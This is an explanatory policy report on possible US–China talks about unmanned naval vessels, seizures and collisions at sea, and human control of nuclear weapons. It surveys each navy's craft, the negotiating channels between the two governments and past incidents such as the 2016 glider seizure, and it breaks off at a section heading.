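# US–China talks on unmanned vessels, collisions at sea and human control of nuclear weapons

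## Why unmanned craft at sea have become a matter for nuclear-armed states

An unmanned, or "uncrewed", system is a vessel, aircraft or vehicle with no crew aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or its own software does. The United States and China both build such craft for use at sea, and China tests its largest ones off Hainan, the island where it bases its nuclear-armed submarines. Talks between the two governments about these craft would have to cover collisions and seizures at sea and the effect of the craft on nuclear forces. They would also touch on the Lima statement of November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

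### Types of craft and who steers them

Sea Hunter is an American unmanned surface vessel (USV) that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed to hunt submarines and clear mines. Zhuhaiyun, a Chinese example, launches and recovers its own aerial, surface and underwater drones, and its tasks include patrols, mapping and marine sampling. Both vessels appear in *Meet Zhuhaiyun, the Chinese Navy's New Autonomous Ship*, an article that is now several years old and so is better evidence of what the two countries were designing then than of what they sail today.

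Boeing builds the Orca, an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV), for the US Navy. China unveiled its first large naval UUV, the five-metre HSU001, in 2019, according to Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles*, an overview on naval analyst H I Sutton's website. The MQ-9 Reaper is a familiar American unmanned aircraft. China's include helicopters designed for launch from ships, which the military showed in Beijing in September 2025, according to Baird Maritime's *What weapons did China put on display at its military parade?*

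The same type of craft may be steered by a remote operator over radio or satellite, by software while a person watches and can step in, or by software alone for hours or weeks. When a craft can no longer communicate with its operators, the condition is called lost link. This is a fault for a Reaper but close to normal for a submerged UUV, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater.

An observer on a passing ship cannot easily tell whether an unmanned craft is remotely piloted or autonomous. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. CNAS expects the share of autonomous craft to grow, partly because each side plans to disrupt the other's communications in a war, which would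 make craft that depend on an operator useless. A rule that treats the two kinds differently would be hard to apply, because a captain may not know which kind he is looking at.

### What the two navies have

China displayed two large unmanned underwater vehicles, the AJX002 and the HSU100, at the September 2025 parade in Beijing. Both are close to 20 metres long, and before the parade Naval News' *What The World Is About To Learn About China’s Extra-Large Underwater Drones* described them as almost too big for a tank transporter. According to an AFP report on SpaceWar, which draws on Naval News, China has the world's largest programme of such vehicles, with at least five types.

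The purpose of the two craft is less clear. A defence analyst told AFP that the AJX002 was presumably a reconnaissance design and that the HSU100 was said to lay mines, but Covert Shores labels the AJX002 as the minelayer. Since specialists with good photographs disagree about which vehicle lays mines, a sonar operator with a faint contact is unlikely to be able to tell.

China is testing larger craft, too. In September 2025 Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized 'XXL' Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* reported that two very large uncrewed submarines, which Beijing had not revealed, were at Hainan, each hidden inside a floating dock. They may be competing prototypes. Covert Shores gives a length of 45 metres for both, but The Insider's *Китай построил первое в мире судно-носитель для беспилотных подводных лодок*, a Russian-language summary of Naval News from September 2026, describes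 two types, of 35 and 45 metres. It also describes a ship under construction in Shanghai that seems meant to carry them, with a hangar for about four. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc gấp rút hoàn thiện mẫu hạm tàu ngầm*, citing the American site The War Zone, reports that a second, smaller carrier ship had appeared at a yard in Guangzhou by October. It also repeats a claim that Chinese UUVs could run on a disposable reactor and carry nuclear weapons. That claim is unverified, and a delegation should not base a position on it, but it shows why CNAS wants the two governments to agree to keep nuclear weapons off all unmanned craft.

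Analysts on the two sides interpret this programme very differently. Naval News, as summarised by The Insider, says the largest craft could operate far from home, including off the American west coast in a period of tension. Yan Zheping, who directs work on unmanned systems at Harbin Engineering University, wrote in a Chinese shipbuilding journal that the very large models serve regional security and defensive reconnaissance near the shore, along with civilian research. VietTimes, which reported on his paper in *"Siêu drone" Trung Quốc khiến giới chuyên gia quốc phòng Mỹ*, calls it the first public explanation of what the craft are for. Yan is a designer, not a navy spokesman, so his account is not binding, but it is the natural starting point for a Chinese delegation.

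These comparisons name one American craft, the Orca, which Covert Shores calls the US Navy's only combat-oriented design of this class. VietTimes gives its length as 15 metres, and Naval News puts the Chinese prototypes at six to eight times its size. The comparisons cover types of craft and do not show how many Orcas or USVs the US Navy has in service, or how many UUVs the Chinese navy has beyond those on trial. The Reaper is an operational aircraft. The parade vehicles exist as hulls, which does not prove that any unit operates them, and the 35- and 45-metre craft are prototypes. Covert Shores believes that China is moving quickly from experiment to mass production and predicts that it will arm its UUVs well before other navies do.

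The articles also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Sutton writes for Naval News and runs Covert Shores, and The Insider and AFP both draw on Naval News. Before talks begin, an American delegation needs the US Navy's own figures, from budget documents and the fleet, and it should expect its Chinese counterparts to dispute whatever it says about the Chinese navy.

### Nuclear forces, and the systems that control them

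An SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. States build SSBNs so that some of their nuclear weapons survive a surprise attack, since an enemy must find a submarine to destroy it. The figures below are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

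| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | about 34, very uncertain |
| SSBNs | 14 | 6 |
| Missiles the SSBNs can carry | 280 | 72 |
| Warheads for those missiles | 1,895, of which about 970 are aboard | 72 |

More than half of the deployed American warheads are on submarines. About one in nine warheads in China's whole stockpile is meant for submarines, and it is unclear whether any of these go to sea in peacetime. The Pentagon has described near-continuous patrols by Chinese ballistic missile submarines since 2021. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, report that some US officials privately believe the patrolling boats carry warheads. They have found no confirmation, and they note that China's leadership has long been reluctant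 to hand warheads to the armed services. The patrols also have gaps, as satellite images from 8 March 2026 show four of the six boats at the Longpo base on Hainan and the other two at a shipyard.

The Chinese boats are also noisy by American and Russian standards. Kristensen and colleagues think that in a war China would keep them inside a protected area in the South China Sea or, further north, the Bohai Sea. The boats' newest missile has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres, so it cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. The force is small and works from a few known places, and foreign navies already try to track it. A Chinese commander who finds an unmanned craft near Hainan therefore has reason to suspect that it is looking for submarines, even if it is mapping the seabed.

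Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. According to Kristensen and Korda, the Pentagon believes that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars could then confirm the warning, probably early enough for China to fire back before the incoming warheads land. In November 2025, China repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. But if its leaders want to be able to launch on warning, they have only minutes to judge whether the warning is true.

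Artificial intelligence already has some part in nuclear weapons systems. Kristensen and Korda report the common assumption that it is used for supporting work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, but not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. This assumption is hard to verify because these systems are among the most secret that any state owns. Human control means that people, not software, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is disputed whether this requirement also covers the sensors and analysis used to warn those people of an attack.

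The two governments use the remaining term, strategic stability, in two senses. In the older sense, two nuclear-armed states are stable when neither sees an advantage in striking first, because each knows that the other could still retaliate with devastating effect. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing on "constructive strategic stability". Rust (2026), in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, reads this as something much broader, a steady relationship with cooperation, managed competition and differences that stay within bounds. Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks that stability in the broad sense could make the nuclear kind easier to reach. He adds that China has long wanted the United States to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side can fully block the other's retaliation. A drafter who uses "strategic stability"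 in a text about unmanned craft should settle which sense is meant, since a promise not to threaten the other side's SSBNs follows fairly directly from the older sense but hardly at all from the broader one.

### From an encounter to a nuclear decision

These subjects are linked by the fear that an incident involving an unmanned craft could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. The craft might meet a ship or aircraft of the other side, leading to a collision, a seizure or a near miss. Officers could then misread what the craft was doing, mistaking a survey vehicle for a minelayer, or a craft that has lost its control link for one approaching deliberately. If this happens close to submarines, bombers or warning sensors, they may conclude that the other side is preparing to attack their nuclear forces. Their leaders would then have to decide quickly, using information that software may have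 helped sort, whether to disperse those forces, raise their alert level or use them before they are lost.

In March 2023 a Russian military pilot who was deliberately harassing an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea collided with it, and the drone crashed in international waters. The incident did not lead to fighting between the two countries. CNAS doubts that any agreement would have stopped the pilot.

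Unmanned craft have also struck nuclear forces. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine sent drones against Russia's long-range bombers deep inside Russian territory. Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, treats the operation as evidence that such craft could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. The operation is evidence that they can hit nuclear forces, but it is weaker evidence that such strikes lead to nuclear war, because Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It also involved no misreading of intent, since Ukraine attacked deliberately during a war, and the targets were parked aircraft, not submarines at sea.

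The other two links are so far only feared. In no public case has the United States or China mistaken an unmanned craft for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, or rushed a nuclear decision because of one. CNAS concedes that few major wars have begun with a close encounter between ships or aircraft, but it gives three reasons to worry about these two countries. An incident would probably take place in waters that China claims and the United States regards as international, so the two would disagree from the start about who was at fault. Their military hotlines have gone largely unused. And both forces stand to gain a great deal from shooting first, since a surprise missile salvo can decide a naval battle in minutes. CNAS also sees a restraint in Chinese doctrine, which emphasizes keeping "effective control" of a crisis. These arguments make the sequence plausible but don't establish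 how likely it is. They are enough to justify writing rules for the encounter itself, where a remedy is easiest and there are real cases to learn from.

### What a negotiator has to produce

The work requires six products, including a channel for talks and an agenda that both capitals will accept. The channel could be the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air, or the dialogue on AI that the two governments agreed to in September 2026. Settling the agenda is difficult when one side wants to discuss collisions and the other wants to discuss surveillance near its coast.

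Rules for encounters come next. Ships already follow the 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs), and navies have a voluntary 2014 code (CUES) on signals and manoeuvres for unexpected encounters. The US and Chinese militaries also have their own Rules of Behavior from 2014. CNAS recommends amending such agreements to cover unmanned craft. It counts this among confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its forces. The rules also need a warning procedure, so that a government whose craft has lost contact with its operators or is not operating as intended can tell the other government before someone shoots at the craft.

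The human-control text has to specify which decisions people make, and at which points in NC3, in words that both governments can sign and later apply. Few individuals understand ships, software and nuclear forces, so each side needs a delegation that covers all three. Some members may be officials in formal talks (Track 1). Others may do the preparatory work in meetings of officials and outside experts (Track 1.5) or of outside experts alone (Track 2).

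## Which channels exist and where to hold the talks

The United States and China have seven official channels where they could discuss parts of this agenda. Who attends each one matters more than its formal mandate, because a naval officer cannot speak for his government on nuclear command and a trade official cannot write a signalling rule for ships.

| Channel | Subject | Who meets | How often |
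|---|---|---|---|
| MMCA | Safety at sea and in the air | Naval and air officers | Working group twice a year, plenary once |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Defence policy in general | A Pentagon deputy assistant secretary and a general from China's military diplomacy office | Nominally once a year |
| Theatre-commander calls | Operations in one region | The heads of the US Indo-Pacific Command and China's Southern Theatre Command | No fixed rhythm; first call September 2024 |
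| Arms-control consultation | Nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, outer space | Senior diplomats | One round, November 2023 |
| Geneva AI talks | Risks of AI | White House and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry | One round, May 2024 |
| AI Dialogue | Risks and benefits of AI, incidents | The US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice-premier | First round September 2026, next planned for November |
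| P5 process | Nuclear risks and duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Diplomats of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | Regular meetings under a rotating coordinator |

Delegates to these bodies review what has happened, exchange positions and prepare texts, but they need ministers or presidents to commit their governments. For example, the two defence ministers signed the 2014 Rules of Behavior, while the MMCA delegates only review how well ships and aircraft follow them.

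### The MMCA and its record

The 1998 agreement set up consultations but contains no rules for ships. It provides for an annual meeting, for working groups when both sides want them and for special meetings on a particular concern, so the two militaries could take up unmanned craft without amending it. The annual plenary reviews the year's working groups and plans the next meetings. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the American headquarters for the region, two officers led the delegations at the session in Qingdao on 6–8 November 2024: Major General Jay Bargeron, the command's director of strategic planning and policy, and Rear Admiral Wang Qiang, an assistant to the chief of staff at Chinese naval headquarters. Officers of that rank can work out how a ship should signal to a drone, but they have no authority to discuss where SSBNs patrol or who orders a launch.

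The American delegation at Qingdao included the Coast Guard, but the command listed only the navy and air force on the Chinese side. China's coast guard does much of the patrolling in disputed waters and could easily be the first to reach a drifting American craft. If the MMCA is to deal with seizures, the Chinese delegation needs someone who can speak for the coast guard.

China cancelled the MMCA meetings, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the talks between theatre commanders in a single announcement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to restore military contacts, and the MMCA working group resumed meeting in Honolulu in April 2024. After the Qingdao meeting, the two sides met in Shanghai in April 2025, in Hawaii that November and in Honolulu on 28–29 May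 2026. They held these five meetings in just over two years, through a change of American president and a tariff war. On this pattern, another working group meeting and the plenary would have been due in November 2026, but it is unclear whether they took place.

In December 2020, in an earlier failure unrelated to Taiwan, the Chinese delegation did not join a scheduled video session. The American command accused it of breaking a commitment, and the Chinese navy replied that Washington had pushed for the meeting before the two sides had agreed on the agenda. An American delegation that wants to add unmanned craft to the agenda should get the Chinese navy's agreement well before the meeting.

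The two accounts of the May 2026 meeting show how differently the sides see the forum. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) published a few lines that listed the American services present and described a discussion between operators about reducing "unsafe and unprofessional encounters". The Chinese navy's account is longer and more political. According to *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026), the navy tied the meeting to the two presidents' consensus on strategic stability and said the delegates had assessed how the Rules of Behavior had worked since the 2025 meeting. The navy agreed that communication helps avoid miscalculation, but it also objected to "close-in reconnaissance" and to operations in the name of freedom of navigation.

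Neither account names unmanned systems, and neither does the American account of the Qingdao talks. The delegates may still have raised them, because such readouts leave out most of what the officers discuss. But there is no public MMCA text in which both militaries agree that the subject belongs in their talks. China's objection to reconnaissance could offer a way to raise the subject, since many of the unmanned craft at issue carry out reconnaissance. It also suggests that China may want to discuss where such craft go before it discusses how they behave.

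### The other military and nuclear channels

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks are broader and politically more senior. The officials who attend handle policy, so they can discuss Taiwan, the South China Sea and nuclear matters in one sitting, and they can tell the operators of the MMCA to take up a new topic. The two sides met in Washington in January 2024, after the suspension, and in Beijing that September. The breadth of the talks is also a weakness for this purpose, because a technical item such as lost link competes for time with every other dispute between the two militaries.

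Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Wu Yanan held the first call between theatre commanders in September 2024. Wu's Southern Theatre Command covers the South China Sea, including the waters around Hainan. A call between them would be valuable after a collision there because each can give orders to the forces involved, but this channel is not suited to drafting rules.

The United States and China have held few bilateral talks on nuclear weapons. Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese foreign ministry met in Washington in November 2023 for the first arms-control consultation in years. China suspended the consultations in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, after one round and no agreement. Of all the channels, this one came closest to covering the link between unmanned craft and nuclear forces.

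The P5 process brings together the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. It began in 2009, works by consensus and has been most visible through joint statements. In January 2022 the five governments declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The full text, printed in Spanish in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, also says that each state intends to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, and repeats that the five do not target one another. A drafter could tie human control to the clause on unintended use. But a forum of five diplomatic services has no authority over collisions in the South China Sea, and seeking British and French agreement would add work without resolving anything between the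 United States and China.

### From Geneva to the AI Dialogue

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology sector. They issued no joint statement. Six months later, in the Lima statement, the presidents agreed on the most sensitive question, although the officials' talks had produced no public agreement.

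The present AI Dialogue came out of trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang also took part. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents and wanted a shared view of common goals and threats. Greer said American export controls were not on the agenda in the AI discussions.

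Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry described the New York session as the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. That wording excludes the Geneva talks without denying that they happened. It also shows that the economic and trade side of the Chinese government was running the new forum. The foreign ministry announced what the presidents agreed at their Washington summit that week. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the ministry as saying the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with another exchange in November. A White House statement was similar but used Trump's term, "super intelligence". The agreement also included the incident channel, a line for reporting AI incidents.

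Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, likewise gives November as the deadline for the next exchange. China's public tone was warm, and its description of the dialogue in the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) puts development of the technology ahead of its dangers.

Bessent's remarks suggest what he expects to discuss. In September he named uncontrollable agents and hostile non-state groups, including hackers, as dangers on which both sides might agree, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US–China Relations that he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in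 Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the Straits Times preview quotes the same passage, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the speech in similar terms. Bessent did not mention ships, submarines or nuclear command in any of these remarks.

### What happened in November 2026

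The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the two sides had confirmed the promised exchange for the 27th, evidently of November, and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. The article named He and Bessent as the chairs of the September round but did not say who would lead the next one. This single report predates the session, so without a readout from either government, a negotiator should treat the exchange as planned and not assume that it took place.

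Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their meeting was not a round of the AI Dialogue. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention military decisions. This difference matters for the choice of forum because an American delegation could cite Bessent's account as a mandate to raise military questions in the AI Dialogue, and a Chinese delegation could answer that Xi never gave one.

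The same Chinese account also reports a decision that has had less attention: the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive" relationship of strategic stability. Wu Xinbo, who heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026) that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. Because officials still have to write the plan, it is easier to add to than a finished agreement.

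Later that day the two presidents met Vladimir Putin and issued a joint declaration with four numbered points. The first three cover United Nations reform, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials. The fourth covers nuclear weapons and is two sentences long in the full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The presidents repeat the 2022 formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and state that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text gives no date, venue, chair or level for this dialogue, and does not mention AI, unmanned systems, submarines or human control.

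The Shenzhen text is shorter and weaker than the P5 statement of 2022. It drops the passage about unauthorised or unintended use and the assurance on targeting, and leaves out Britain and France. It adds a promise of dialogue among the United States, China and Russia. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the formula but asked for action on disarmament. Bessent spoke of a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported, but the text commits no one to containing it. China has consistently refused three-way talks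 on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two states.

The declaration may still help someone who wants to open a narrower discussion. China has now accepted risk reduction as a subject in a written document with the United States, and discussing it doesn't require China to count or cut warheads. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Xi called at the summit for open channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. He warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. An American negotiator could quote that warning when proposing rules for drones, since a collision with an empty vessel is minor friction of this kind. Russia's presence is the difficulty, because neither the United States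 nor China has an obvious reason to discuss the vulnerability of its submarines in front of Russia.

### Three places to hold the talks

Extending the MMCA would be the quickest way to begin. Its officers already meet, know how encounters go wrong, and review the Rules of Behavior, to which any provisions on unmanned craft would probably be added. The two sides would need to agree on one new agenda item or a special meeting, but would not need a summit. However, the MMCA cannot deal with human control of nuclear weapons, and its delegates would be unwise to try. It could address the nuclear side of unmanned operations only indirectly, for example through a rule on keeping clear of another navy's submerged vessels, without mentioning what they carry. The talks are also easy to suspend. Beijing did so with one announcement in 2022, and the working group did not meet again for about twenty months.

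The AI Dialogue has the political weight that the MMCA lacks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, and He Lifeng is a vice-premier. Either can take a sentence on human control directly to his president. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve such discussions. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely, however.

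The forum is a poor fit for the subject. The people named so far are finance and trade officials, and their agenda concerns advanced models, rogue software agents and hackers. Many unmanned vessels contain nothing that either government would call super intelligence. If a remotely controlled surface vessel loses its radio link and drifts into a destroyer, that is a shipping accident, and a Chinese delegation could reasonably say that it belongs in another forum. Both governments could add naval officers to the dialogue, but this would change its character, and the commerce ministry might not want to host them.

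Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, disputes unrelated to safety could disrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks three days later, which is some evidence that the forum can survive a dispute over chips. The trade link may even protect the dialogue, since Beijing would put tariff relief at risk by walking out. A collapse of the truce would be a harder test, and it would make little sense for a trade dispute to decide whether the two navies discuss what happens when unmanned vessels lose their control link.

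A major advantage of a separate working group is that it could bring together naval operators, specialists in nuclear command and people who understand the software. No existing channel has members who cover both ships and nuclear forces. The presidents could create the group through their action plan on strategic stability, perhaps when they meet at the Group of 20 summit expected in Miami in December. That label would suit China, which likes the phrase "strategic stability".

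The group would also need a mandate, and the two sides would have to negotiate every word of it. China would probably ask to put close-in reconnaissance on the agenda, and the United States would refuse any item that questioned its right to operate in international waters. Neither would describe its SSBN patrols. A mandate that avoids these disputes might cover "the safe operation of unmanned systems and the prevention of misunderstanding affecting strategic forces", which is vague enough for both to sign and still lets each side raise its concerns. The group would be easy to suspend, as the arms-control consultation's end after one round suggests. If it were formed under the heading of strategic stability, it would also have to deal with the dispute over Taiwan, which Wu says directly affects that stability.

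On balance, the talks should start in the MMCA with collisions, seizures and signals, because the right people already meet there and have authority over the subject. Officials who answer to the presidents should handle the text on human control, in the AI Dialogue if China accepts military questions there and in a small separate group if it does not. The separate group could also take up the questions about submarines and warning systems that the MMCA cannot. Ideally, two or three people would sit in both that group and the MMCA, so that rules for captains do not contradict promises about nuclear forces.

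Dividing the work in this way gives some protection against suspension, because a dispute over chips need not stop a meeting of naval officers. In a crisis over Taiwan, however, Beijing could close every channel at once, including civilian ones. Its August 2022 announcement covered climate talks, counternarcotics work and the repatriation of migrants as well as the military channels. Xi praised cooperation on narcotics and repatriation again in Shenzhen, but Beijing could still withdraw it.

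### Whether safety talks help

Chinese officials have long doubted the premise of safety talks. They believe dangerous encounters happen because American ships and aircraft come close to China, and that the remedy is for them to stay away. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, made the point bluntly at a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, when he advised other countries to look after their own ships, aircraft and waters. The Chinese navy's complaint about close-in reconnaissance in May 2026 reflects the same view. By agreeing to rules that make patrols safer, China may help the United States to run more of them.

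This objection is stronger for unmanned craft than for crewed ones. A navy can already send unmanned vessels where it would hesitate to send sailors, and a Chinese promise not to seize or ram them would remove much of what still discourages it from sending them towards Hainan. An American negotiator who wants that promise should expect to offer something in return, perhaps a commitment to keep the craft a certain distance from naval bases or to limit what they do near submarines.

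The history of the suspension weakens the objection, though. American patrols continued while the MMCA was not meeting, between August 2022 and April 2024, so the lack of talks did not keep them away. It did not make them safer either, as the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. China's interests are also changing. Its navy is building very large unmanned submarines and will want other navies to leave them alone, but it can hardly claim that protection while denying it to American craft.

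American critics of the talks argue that Beijing grants meetings when relations are good and withdraws them as punishment, so the channel closes just when an accident is most dangerous. They say Washington then makes concessions to restart talks that should not have required any. The suspensions of 2022 and 2024 fit this description well. Beijing halted talks over Taiwan both times and did not claim either time that the talks themselves had failed.

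Rules agreed in talks can stay in use after the talks stop. China cancelled the MMCA sessions in 2022 but did not renounce the Rules of Behavior or CUES, so captains could go on using both. Crews can use signals and distances they have practised whether or not the two delegations are meeting. This is a reason to move quickly from discussion to text, and to write the text into each navy's standing orders. It is also a reason not to make concessions to restart talks. If Washington treats the next meeting as useful but not essential, Beijing gains less by cancelling it.

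Even when the talks run, it is hard to show that they reduce danger. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, but the improvement began before the MMCA talks resumed the following April. This suggests that a decision by the leadership in Beijing did more than any exchange between officers. A sceptic can fairly conclude that Chinese pilots behave well when told to. But such an order has to specify what good behaviour is, and the two militaries have not yet publicly agreed on that for encounters with unmanned vessels.

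## How encounters with unmanned craft go wrong

The best-documented encounter between the two navies over an unmanned craft took place on 15 December 2016, about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The unarmed American survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders, low-powered UUVs that travel with the current and collect data on the water. A Chinese submarine rescue ship lowered a small boat, and its crew picked up one of the gliders before the Americans could.

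### The glider seizure of December 2016

*Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, a Pentagon news report by Cronk, describes an incident that happened entirely within a 500-yard area. The Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for the glider back, but the Chinese sailors ignored them and announced as they left that they were "returning to normal operations". The Pentagon said the glider was unclassified and clearly marked.

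The Chinese ship that took the glider returned it to the destroyer USS Mustin near the same place. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) dates the return to 19 December. *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, from the American research institute NBR, gives 20 December, probably because of the time difference. China therefore held the glider for four or five days, depending on the dates used. Cook called the seizure unlawful and promised to raise any further findings through the MMCA. An American delegation could cite this as a precedent for putting unmanned craft on that forum's agenda.

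China's defence ministry gave a different account, reported in China Daily's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). Its spokesman, Yang Yujun, said a naval lifeboat had found an "unidentified device", examined it to protect passing ships, and only then established that it was American. He complained that Washington had dramatized the matter and demanded an end to American reconnaissance and military surveys close to China. The safety explanation is hard to believe, since the Bowditch was close by and in radio contact, but it was convenient, and any navy that finds a craft with nobody aboard can use it.

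The English report also said that China had captured the drone "in its waters". The Diplomat (2016) pointed out that Yang, speaking in Chinese, had mentioned only the "relevant waters of the South China Sea" and that the news agency Xinhua had added the claim. An American negotiator discussing the case should work from the Chinese text.

Several Chinese officers and scholars defended the seizure as a model. *Uncharted Waters* (2016), a survey of their comments on the naval strategy website The Navalist, quotes Senior Captain Cao Weidong of the Chinese navy's research institute, who thought the seizure set operating standards for similar events. Yin Zhuo, a retired rear admiral, wanted China to track such devices, salvage them and decrypt their recordings. NBR's analysis treats the seizure as a purely political act, not as enforcement of a legal zone. Both readings assume that someone in authority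 intended it. If so, a better light or radio signal on the glider would have made no difference, but an agreed duty to return such craft unopened might have.

### Later cases in Asian waters

Since then, most of the public cases have involved craft of apparently Chinese origin in other countries' waters. Wong's *Underwater gliders found in Indonesian Waters* lists three finds: in the Riau Islands in March 2019, in the Masalembu Islands in January 2020 and off Selayar in December 2020. In April 2026 an Indonesian fisherman netted a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 12 feet long near Lombok. The Star's *Indonesian fisherman nets surprise catch* (2026) reports that it bore the logo of the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation, a state-owned builder of submarines and naval vessels.

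The Philippines announced in 2025 that it had also recovered five similar Chinese drones since 2022, all from the nets of local fishermen, according to Al Jazeera's *بالصور.. صياد إندونيسي ينتشل مسيّرة استطلاع صينية طولها 12 قدما*, which cites The Times of London. The Maritime Executive's *Philippine fishermen catch another underwater spy drone* describes one Philippine find that carried a Chinese label for a salinity sensor and had a damaged nose, possibly from an impact. Such markings show who made the parts but do not prove that the Chinese navy operated the craft, and no government seems to have said publicly that it lost one.

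China has also continued to collect American equipment. In June 2024 China Daily reported that the Chinese coast guard had retrieved electronic devices that a US aircraft had dropped near Ren'ai Reef, also called Second Thomas Shoal, which China and the Philippines dispute. The devices carried the label of a company that specialises in submarine detection. China's defence ministry responded that Chinese operations there were completely lawful. The devices were sensors, not vessels, but the ministry could give the same response if China seized a UUV.

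Private operators are a newer complication. On 16 June 2026 a small USV belonging to a Californian manufacturer filmed a Chinese destroyer off Luzon, inside the Philippine exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The company believes it is the first American firm to record such footage, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). A Chinese captain who spotted the boat would probably have taken it for a US Navy vessel, and a complaint through the MMCA would have gone to officers who had no control over the boat.

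### What can fail, and what the other side sees

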